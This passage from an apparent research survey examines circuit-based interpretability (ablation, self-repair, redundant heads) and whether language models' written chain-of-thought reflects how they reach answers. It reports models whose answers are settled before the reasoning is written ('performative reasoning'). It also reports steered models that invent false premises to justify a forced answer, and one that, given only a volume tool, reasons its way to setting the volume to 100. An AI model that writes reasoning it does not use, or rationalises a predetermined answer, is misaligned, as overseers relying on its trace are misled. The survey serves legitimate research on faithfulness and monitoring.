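Many researchers use learned features instead of neurons. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They hope each feature will stand for one recognisable concept, whereas a neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. Arora and colleagues also found that features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when they used an older method of ranking parts, but the difference disappeared when they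 switched to the method that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe. Features only approximate the model's activity, so a circuit made of them can miss some of what the model does.

A circuit can be narrowed down to less than a whole attention head. The head in the agreement circuit outputs 256 numbers, but Yao and colleagues found that a single direction in that output had about the same effect on the verb as the whole head.

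### Enough for a task, or an account of the model

All of these tasks are narrow. Most compare two next words in sentences built from templates, and the logit difference doesn't measure what happens to any other word. In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%. A circuit could match the full model's logit difference perfectly and still give the highest probability to a third word that the full model would never predict.

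Even on the chosen task, the model may not rely on a faithful circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, but that other parts of the full model may make up for the circuit's loss. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that the worse of two circuits of the same size can score better on faithfulness. In one group of such cases, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered performance on new examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

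The test can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most researchers keep every outgoing connection of the parts they select. The circuit can then use connections that the search never identified.

The parts of a circuit may also have other functions. In Gao and colleagues' circuit for quotation marks, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Those 9 account for how the model closes a quotation, but not for everything the components do. A model could have thousands of small, overlapping circuits like this one, in which case no small set of parts would account for the whole model.

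Broader behaviours also seem to need larger circuits. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 79 attention heads kept only about 60% of the model's preference for the right answer. With 189 heads, the circuit did better than the intact model, so it still didn't match the model exactly. The paper acknowledges that this mechanism isn't a sparse circuit in the usual sense.

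## The view that computation is spread across the network

On this view, a small circuit describes only part of how a model produces a behaviour. Supporters accept that a few heads or neurons can be enough to perform a simple task under test conditions. They argue that the intact network also has backup routes, many overlapping rules and large groups of components that each have a small effect, and that the usual tests tend to miss these.

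### When other parts take over

Researchers often judge how important a part of the network is by ablating it. This works badly if another part can do the same job. Suppose heads A and B can each add 2 points to the score of the right answer, but B stays inactive while A is working. The rest of the network contributes 1 point. The score is 3 before A is ablated and still 3 afterwards, because B takes over, so the test misses A's contribution.

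| Heads removed | Score | Apparent importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 |

If two attention heads can do the same job, someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing heads in combination solves this problem, but there are many combinations to test. Even GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three.

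Real networks behave somewhat like this. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, and the total effect, which is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information.

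When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches parts off during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

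Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads, across several families of models and on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the remaining 0.3. In the experiments, self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Removing a head that had supported the right token sometimes even raised that token's logit.

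Some of this happens without any other part taking over. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects its overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so S falls to a smaller value, S′, and the division makes everything that remains larger:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 10, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a lost contribution of 0.5, the change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though the output of every other part is unchanged. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for around 30% of self-repair.

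A more recent case shows almost complete redundancy. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) trained a modified model the size of GPT-2 small and tested whether it chose the right mark, single or double, to close quoted text. Removing two attention heads from the proposed circuit left 1,256 of 1,280 choices correct. Removing the whole circuit left 710 correct, not far above the 640 expected from guessing.

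Defenders of small circuits can reply that self-repair doesn't show that computation is spread out in the intact model. In the invented example, B contributes nothing unless someone removes A, so a circuit containing only A correctly describes the normal run. Researchers can check this by measuring direct effects, or by holding later parts at their normal activity while ablating an earlier one. Self-repair is still a serious problem for anyone who infers that a part was unused because ablating it did no harm.

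### Many small rules

A circuit may also be hard to find because the model has no single procedure for the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) cites work by Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one algorithm.

An invented example shows how this could work. To add 36 and 59, a model might apply three rules:

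- The sizes of the two numbers suggest a total in the nineties, so every number from 90 to 99 gets 2 points.
- The last digits are 6 and 9, so every number ending in 5 gets 2 points.
- One number is even and the other odd, so every odd number gets 1 point.

The right answer, 95, gets 5 points and no other number gets more than 3. None of the rules calculates the sum. Without the rule about odd numbers, 95 still wins by 2 points, so an ablation would make that rule look useless. Without the rule about last digits, 95 ties with 91, 93, 97 and 99.

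For 12 + 30, the model would need different rules about size and last digits. A circuit found on one sample of sums could therefore lack rules that other sums require. This fits the mixture of lookup and calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other tasks may also rely on several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues cite a study that found three interacting mechanisms for tracking which object is in which box, a task that earlier researchers had explained with one circuit.

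Their own results seem at first to favour a single arithmetic circuit. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the connections behind sums such as "10 + 50 =", and kept the top 5%. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 1.00 on sums worded as English questions. Circuits found on three English wordings also worked on one another's questions, with scores of at least 0.96.

Both findings could be true, because each connection in these circuits joins whole attention heads or whole MLPs. One MLP contains thousands of neurons, which might apply many different rules. All the sums could pass through the same MLPs but use different neurons, so a circuit with few MLPs could contain many rules. Circuits made of neurons could separate these rules, but a complete account of addition might still be a long list of them.

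### A task that needs 189 heads

The circuit in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* consists of 189 of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-4B. The prompts give example sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for compliments and "bar" for complaints, and then a new sentence to label. About 20 "writer" heads store each example sentence's class at the position of its label. When the model answers, about 90 "reader" heads attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy them. About two dozen "brake" heads make the most recent label less likely.

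The test of the circuit has three steps:

1. Run the model normally at every position before the last one.
2. At the last position, keep the circuit's heads and the late MLPs. Replace the output of every other head with its average over similar prompts, or with its output on another such prompt.
3. Measure the margin, which is the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

This covers only the final step, reading out the answer, because the intact model has already stored the information at the labels. With labels like "foo" and "bar", the intact model had a margin of 0.55, which makes the right label about 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one. When the outputs of all heads outside the circuit were replaced with those from another prompt, the margin was about 1.44, which makes the right label about 4.2 times as likely. When the same number of randomly chosen heads took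 the circuit's place, the margin was slightly below zero.

The circuit scores higher than the full model because the test disables late heads outside the circuit, which on balance suppress the answer. The circuit's 189 heads include the two dozen already known to suppress it. Removing those two dozen from the intact model raises its margin by 1.39 on a related set of prompts, and leaves it biased towards the last label in the prompt. A circuit that scores higher than the full model therefore leaves out part of what the model does, even if that part lowers the score.

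Every part of a minimal circuit is necessary. Here, removing any single head lowered the margin by at most 0.14, and removing any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. No single reader or brake is therefore necessary in the intact model. But removing 20 readers together lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers barely changed it. The study doesn't include Wang and colleagues' weaker test, which counts a head as necessary if removing it matters once certain other heads are gone. In the invented example with A and B, both heads would fail the strict test but pass the weaker one.

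The paper attributes this spread to the weakness of single heads. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. But weakness can't be the only reason, because amplifying a few readers doesn't make up for removing the others. In a test with rare words as labels, removing 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of that, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The other readers must carry information that those three lack.

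One reply is to treat a group of heads as the unit. In Llama-3.2-3B, none of the 288 heads tested changed the margin by more than 0.12 on its own, but removing the 24 that seemed to hold it down most, all together, raised it by 1.90. Someone searching for one important head would have found nothing, yet the group has a clear function and sits in a limited range of layers. This is a good reply if the aim is to understand the mechanism, because what the group does can be described briefly even though it contains many heads.

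The scores are more sensitive to how the test is set up. In an earlier version of the test, a 79-head circuit appeared to outperform the intact model by 0.49. The replacement activity had come from the same sentences with another pair of labels, so it carried information about the right answer. With properly matched prompts, the same circuit scored 0.28 below the intact model.

### Circuits that fit some inputs and not others

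If a circuit explains how a model does a task, it should still work when the wording changes. Rai and colleagues tested this with 32 versions of four tasks in three models. They changed one thing at a time, such as the number of people in a sentence or the position of the relevant item in a list. For each pair of versions, they tested the circuit found on one version on the other, and compared its performance with that of the circuit found on the other version. They counted the first circuit as failing to transfer only if it did worse by more than resampling the test questions would normally produce.

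Of 136 pairs, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. In one of the seven, the prompt listed eight objects in eight boxes and asked what was in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the third box had a faithfulness of 0.39 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. In the indirect-object task, when names such as Mary were replaced with labels such as "Person X", circuits failed to transfer in either direction in all three models.

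The 86 one-way failures are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the circuit found on sentences with three people scored 0.98 on sentences with two, but the two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on sentences with three. The model may not need some parts for shorter sentences that it needs for longer ones, in which case the two-person circuit is only part of the same mechanism.

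The main method gave scores below zero only when a circuit was tested on a different task. For example, GPT-2 small's circuit for continuing a repeated sequence scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task. An older search method also gave negative scores within a task, but some of those circuits scored below zero even on the kind of prompt they came from, so these scores are weak evidence about wording.

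Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of repeated sequences and indirect-object sentences. The circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.63 on both tasks, although the circuit found for each task alone did badly on the other. We therefore can't tell from a high faithfulness score whether a circuit contains one mechanism or two.

Their remedy is to estimate which connections matter for each example, group examples with similar patterns, and then find a circuit for each group. On GPT-2's mixture of two tasks, this produced seven groups, each with examples from only one task. The method was less successful at separating versions of a single task. In the seven pairs where neither version's circuit transferred to the other, it mostly kept the versions apart, but only four of those pairs gave circuits that clearly covered different versions, and random grouping also produced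 some separation in two. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping.

Taken further, this approach leads to a separate circuit for each prompt, like those Wu and Barez built. Such a circuit can't fail on another wording, because it is meant to explain only the wording it was built from. To explain a task, researchers would still have to show which circuits belong together.

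### One failure in 512

Failures can also be too rare to affect an average. Somani looked for circuits that were always right on two tasks, closing a quotation and closing a square or curly bracket with the matching type. Somani chose each circuit using one set of prompts, tested it on new prompts, then added those to the original set and started again.

| New prompts | Quotation circuit | Bracket circuit |
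|---|---|---|
| 256 | All correct | 247 correct |
| 256 | All correct | 255 correct |
| 512 | 511 correct | All correct |

The perfect bracket circuit in the last round contained all 144 of the model's attention heads, while the quotation circuit had only 17 connections. Both tasks require the same simple operation, finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference probably reflects how this model learned them.

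A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a circuit is perfect. If a circuit fails on 1 prompt in 512, a test of 256 random prompts has a 61% chance of finding no failures ((511/512)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.61).

Somani replied by building a circuit that a computer could check, replacing an attention head with a short program, freezing the rest of the model and adjusting only the program's connections to it. The resulting circuit had three connections, and the computer verified in exact arithmetic that it gave the right answer on all 1,280 listed prompts. But the proof covers only the altered model on those prompts, and Somani reports another input on which that model fails. The proof also doesn't show that the original model used the same method. Gao and colleagues avoid replacing parts afterwards by training with sparse weights, but they too explain a specially built model.

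### Different circuits that pass the same test

Redundancy also means that a correct-looking circuit may not be the only one. In the example with heads A and B, a circuit with just one of these heads scores 3, the same as the full model, whichever head it includes. The two possible circuits are both perfectly faithful, even though they contain different heads. A completeness test would reveal the problem.

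In the mixing experiments, two circuits of the same size in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic, but they shared only 43% of their connections. One was found on arithmetic alone and the other on a mixture of arithmetic and the box task. Rai and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

Part of the disagreement is noise. Rai and colleagues split the examples of one task version in half and found a circuit on each half. Of the connections that appeared in either circuit, 58% appeared in both. If the circuits were the same size, about 73% of each one's connections were also in the other, and the rest depended on which examples were in the sample.

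Circuits that look different may still share a core that accounts for most of their performance. Five percent of the connections in a large model is tens of thousands, and many of these may hardly matter. Researchers could look for connections that recur across samples and search methods, then test whether those alone are enough to perform the task. But a shared core won't always exist. The circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B have no head in common, and no score on the normal task can show which one the model uses, so researchers have to examine what A and B do when the model runs intact.

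### What "localised" can mean

A claim that a computation is localised is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the inputs, the unit and the tolerance for error. On Somani's bracket task, for example, a sparser circuit was enough if one error in 256 was acceptable, but the circuit that made no errors on 512 new prompts used every head. The unit matters just as much, because addition may pass through a few MLPs and still depend on a great many neurons. Researchers also need to say what they replaced the removed parts with, because that choice alone reversed the result for the 79-head circuit.

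The two views conflict less than they seem to. The readers in Qwen3-4B are spread over about 90 heads, but they are concentrated in the upper layers and share one function. Whether that counts as localised depends on whether the goal is to find the mechanism, describe it or switch it off by removing a few parts.

To explain one particular answer, researchers have to trace the run that produced it. A circuit that reproduces 98% of a model's answers may not have produced that one, because the model could have used a backup route or a rule that the circuit lacks.

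## When is the answer settled: before, during or after the reasoning is written?

Researchers can track when the answer becomes predictable in a particular run. If they can read the final answer from the model's activations before it writes any reasoning, the answer may have come from internal computation or recall, and the reasoning may have been added afterwards. If the answer becomes readable only as the steps accumulate, the written reasoning probably helped to produce it. In some cases, the answer might not be settled until the reasoning ends.

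Models settle some answers early and others late, and the difficulty of the question explains much of the difference. But even when an answer is readable early, the model may not have settled on it.

### Three ways to read an unfinished answer

Researchers can train a probe to predict which answer a model will give. They collect many runs, label each with the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct, and train the probe on the activations at a chosen point in the text. They then test it on runs that weren't used in training.

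Forced answering needs no training. Researchers cut the reasoning trace short, add text such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the probability the model assigns to each option.

For comparison, a second language model predicts the answer from the text of the unfinished trace alone, or labels the text as not yet favouring any option.

Suppose a model takes 20 steps to answer a multiple-choice question. After step 2, the probe of its activations gives option B a 95% probability, and the model also answers B if forced to answer then, but the reader of the text can't identify B until step 15. For 13 steps, the model wrote as if the question were open while its activations already indicated B. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this performative reasoning. If all three methods had identified B at about step 15, the text would have revealed the answer about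 as early as the activations did.

### Answers that are readable before the trace

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, just before the reasoning began.

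For each layer, they averaged the activations for the training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new question's score is the cosine of the angle between its activations and w. The researchers report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also shuffled the answer options, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting the letter A or B.

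The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

| Task | AUC across the five models | Average change in accuracy when the model writes a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues conclude that on logical deduction the models work out the answer while writing, so probes have less to read beforehand. The order of the tasks fits this, but how much traces help is only loosely related to how well the probes do. Traces helped almost as much on sport, where the probes usually did well. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its trace (from 65.4% to 89.6%), but its answers were also the easiest to predict beforehand. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were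 the hardest to predict. A low AUC may partly reflect random variation, because a model that is close to guessing is hard to predict at any point.

A misleading trace could still change the early answers. When the researchers replaced the trace with three dots, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the models could usually give the same answer without it. But when the researchers supplied a trace containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, even though the probes had been almost perfect on that task.

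### Pushing a model towards the other answer

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models. At every position after the prompt, they added a multiple of w to the activations x in the layer where the probe worked best:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative α towards no. A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model, and a model that answers at random will change about half of its yes-or-no answers. The researchers therefore also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w, which changed up to about 50% of the answers. Pushing along w changed more answers in every case, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models.

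The traces often changed along with the answers. After a push towards yes, one model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support its new answer. In another case, a model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

A language model acting as judge assessed a sample of 200 such traces. It found that 47 had false premises that supported the conclusion, 40 had true premises that didn't, 108 had both faults, and 5 were sound. Because more than half had both faults, it is harder to argue that steering changed the answer but left the steered model's reasoning ability intact.

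Cox and colleagues take the non sequiturs as evidence that the answer did not come from the written reasoning. But the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have affected that answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the answer begins.

The same steering method changed the answers of the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B no more than random pushes did, even on anachronisms, where the AUC was again above 0.9. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger steering effects in two other small reasoning models, on the decision whether to call an external tool. Probes predicted this decision before the reasoning began with an AUC above 0.9, and the strongest pushes reversed it in 11% to 79% of cases. One model, asked to play a song when its only tool was a volume control, originally explained that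 it couldn't. When pushed, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Pushing along an unrelated direction reversed no decisions. Here too, though, the steering continued throughout the reasoning, so the results don't show that the activations before the reasoning fixed the decision.

### Easy and hard questions in larger models

Boppana and colleagues applied probes, forced answering and a trace reader to two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a checked version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps.

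A probe that examined one token at a time correctly predicted R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux only 32% of the time. An attention probe, which examines all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each one, was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the text.

The paper argues that its attention probe reads out an answer rather than computing one, because a probe trained on random labels scored only 28%. This is weak support, since no probe could learn anything useful from random labels. The attention probe might still combine clues that the model hadn't yet combined.

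On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, well before the reader could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise the contrast with a measure of performativity:

performativity = |average slope of probe accuracy − average slope of reader accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over a whole trace, and the reader's rises from 20% to 90%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.70, so performativity is the difference, 0.55. If both slopes were 0.60, it would be zero. The same formula works with forced answers in place of the probe.

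| Model and test set | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference in performativity between easy and hard questions is very large for R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS. But performativity compares only how fast the reader's and the probe's accuracies rise. A reader that stayed 20 points less accurate than the probe throughout would give a performativity of zero, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the trace reveals everything the probe can detect.

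Answers also became readable earlier in larger models. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's average accuracy was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one, and 88% for R1 itself. This fits the effect of difficulty, since the same question is harder for a smaller model. But the distilled models are built on Qwen2.5, so size isn't the only difference. If the trend continues, today's strongest models will settle even more questions early, but outside researchers can't use probes to check this in models whose weights are secret.

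### Backtracking and stopping early

Traces often contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", which would be misleading if the model's answer were already fixed. Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark the steps at which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These traces had about 2 marked steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the others.

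According to the abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but a factor of about two doesn't support a claim that strong. The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the results varied by test set and by the length of the window. Backtracking therefore suggests that the model is uncertain about a question, but doesn't reliably mark when its answer changes.

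In individual traces, the probe's prediction can still closely match the written reasoning. In a question about Python 3, the probe first reached 90% confidence in an answer that assumed Python 2. At step 38, the discussion in the trace moved to the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

If the answer is already settled, the model should not need the rest of the trace. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% on MMLU-Redux, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. Even on the harder questions, where the trace seemed to contribute to the answer, much of it came after the answer was settled.

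### How far difficulty explains the timing

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used probes on 12 tasks and found a similar pattern. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe's prediction stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit in writing, then rose above 90%. On simpler tasks the researchers found an early signal, which they describe as a rough impression based on familiar patterns, not a worked-out plan. This fits the argument that a long enough calculation has to be written out.

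Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, appear to disagree. They forced three open models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces and recorded the model's confidence each time. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence most over the previous sentence. For GPT-OSS-20B, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the answer usually emerged suddenly. The boundary often came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 26B, but after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that its position depends mainly on the model family and less on difficulty.

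But they left out every question that a model could answer correctly without a trace. Other researchers found the earliest answers on those questions, so the results may be compatible. A question's difficulty may determine whether a model has an answer before it writes, while the model's training determines how long it keeps writing once it has one.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared when the activations of nine open models favoured the correct answer with when that answer appeared in the trace. The two agreed at 61.9% of steps. Agreement tended to be lower where traces improved accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42), the opposite of what the effect of difficulty would suggest.

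This is weak evidence against the effect of difficulty. One planning test, ProsQA, accounts for much of the correlation, and the rank-based version was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues also counted the trace as having reached the answer as soon as the correct words appeared, even if the model was only listing the right option among several. Some mismatches may therefore be cases where the text named the answer before the model favoured it.

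### What a probe may be reading instead

A probe can also predict the final answer by detecting something that only correlates with it. In one of Cox and colleagues' questions, a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone. The activations could represent that anachronism before the model had chosen an answer. Cox and colleagues partly accept this. When they converted their probes into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible", and they suggest that the probes read these concepts rather than a stored yes or no.

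Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the question's text helps avoid mistaking clues in the question for an early decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) did this for a model that decides whether to act or abstain. Through three quarters of the trace, the probe's AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68, not significantly better than the text classifier's 0.631. It reached 0.976 only at the end.

The probe may also be detecting the next word the model will write rather than its final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe trained to predict the next name was right 96.6% of the time, but one trained to predict the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, slightly better than guessing (18.6%).

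Han and colleagues got the reverse result with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. Even before the trace had referred to any option, an attention probe predicted the final answer much more accurately than it predicted the next option the model would mention. When the model's answer was wrong, the probe predicted that wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was detecting the model's choice rather than the correct answer. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, so Han and colleagues can't say what caused the reversal. The Qwen3-8B result does suggest that early signals on multiple-choice questions reflect more than the next word the model will write.

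Even if a probe reads the model's current choice, that choice may be only a first guess. In the tool-calling experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues, the probe's readings before and at the end of the reasoning trace matched just over 80% of the time, so the model may have changed its decision in almost a fifth of cases. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It usually recommended walking, although the car has to be there. In five of six runs where it correctly answered "drive", a tool for interpreting activations still read "walk" just before the answer. Six runs are too few to establish much, and the tool's readings were sensitive to how Jo worded the questions put to it.

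*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model is committed at a given point only if its forced answer is correct there and at every later point tested. By this definition, models doing arithmetic usually committed near the end of the trace, even though probes could read information about the carries from the prompt.

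### What forced answering adds

Forced answering makes the model run on text it wouldn't have written, and each forward pass can do new computation. If a model has to complete "47 × 6 =" at once and gives 282, it may have computed or recalled the product only then, so the result doesn't show that it had done so before the researchers forced it to answer. As Scalena and colleagues note, the added text also pushes the model to commit when it might have continued to consider other answers.

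Cutting the trace can also hide an answer. For two of the distilled models, Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall. They suggest that a model cut off mid-step may give whatever answer its current working makes plausible.

An answer that is settled halfway through the trace may still depend on the text written before that point. After a model writes "40 × 6 = 240, 7 × 6 = 42", a probe might detect 282 before the total appears, but the model may have computed it from the written products. Scalena and colleagues tested this dependence by altering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces for hard competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the commitment boundary and cut the trace there, 61% of answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they left that part intact and altered 20%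 of the numbers after it. The text before the boundary had therefore helped to produce the answer.

Few answers seem to remain unsettled once the reasoning is written. Probes can usually predict the answer almost perfectly by the end of the reasoning, but the text has often stated the conclusion by then, so the probes may only be detecting what is already written.

### Settled answers and real checks

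Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. Much of this text is hedging and rechecking. But when they altered half of the numbers in it, 28% of the answers changed, so it may have some effect. Some of the altered numbers may have restated the answer itself, so this result doesn't show that the rechecking mattered.

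A real check often leaves the answer unchanged because there was no mistake to find. Suppose a model's first answer is right in 95 of 100 cases, and its check corrects 2 of the 5 errors. Removing the check would change only 2 answers, so on average the check would look almost useless. The 3% of accuracy that R1 lost when Boppana and colleagues stopped it early could include errors that a check would have corrected.

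Li and colleagues found some evidence that most of this later text isn't useful checking. When they replaced the text of steps where the model's leaning had stopped changing, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. But this is again an average, and most of the answers may not have needed correcting. A better test would use traces in which the first answer is wrong, and compare how often the model corrects it with and without the later steps.

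## Does changing the written reasoning change the answer?

Researchers edit, remove or replace a model's trace to find out what it would have answered if the trace had been different. Probes and forced answers can't show this, though they can show when an answer becomes predictable. Changing the trace often changes the answer, especially on hard tasks, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of change. The results can also mislead researchers about where the original answer came from.

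### Separating the question from the trace

A question can influence an answer directly or by way of the trace. Zaman and Srivastava separated these influences for hints, and the same method, called mediation analysis, works for any change to the question. Let Y(q, t) be the chance that the model gives the original answer when it sees question q and trace t. If q₀ is the original question with its own trace t₀, and q₁ is a changed question with its trace t₁, then

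indirect effect = Y(q₀, t₀) − Y(q₀, t₁)

direct effect = Y(q₀, t₀) − Y(q₁, t₀)

Here are some invented figures for 47 × 6 and 47 × 7:

| Question | Trace written for | Chance of answering 282 |
|---|---|---|
| 47 × 6 | 47 × 6 | 0.95 |
| 47 × 6 | 47 × 7 | 0.35 |
| 47 × 7 | 47 × 6 | 0.75 |
| 47 × 7 | 47 × 7 | 0.02 |

The indirect effect is 0.60 and the direct effect is 0.20. Changing both the question and the trace lowers the chance by 0.93, more than the sum of the two effects (0.80). A gap like this arises when either the question or the trace is sometimes enough on its own to produce the answer, so the answer changes only if both are changed.

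*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) measured these effects as drops in accuracy. In one pair of yes-or-no questions, the first asked whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the second replaced Vulcan with Neptune. On GSM8K word problems, swapping the trace lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56.3 percentage points, while changing the question lowered it by 1.0. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the trace was swapped and 30.0 when the question was changed. On yes-or-no questions, though, swapping the trace had the larger effect on GPT-4 (40.0 points against 22.2). A small indirect effect, meaning a small drop from swapping the trace, isn't necessarily a fault, since it is reasonable to disregard an argument about Neptune when the question is about Vulcan.

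*Bypassing the Rationale* patches the activations at the trace's positions and gives each answer a mediation score between 0 and 1. Some GSM8K answers scored zero, some depended strongly on the trace, and others fell in between. The paper defines "bypass" as 1 minus this score and interprets it as computation that avoids the trace. This interpretation is too simple if the model can reach the same answer with or without the trace, because it may have used the trace even when patching changed nothing.

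### Four early tests

The best-known tests date from 2023. In *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and interfered with its traces in four ways:

- They cut the trace off after each sentence and made the model answer.
- They had a second model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the first model write the rest.
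- They had another model reword the beginning of the trace without seeing the question.
- They replaced the whole trace with dots.

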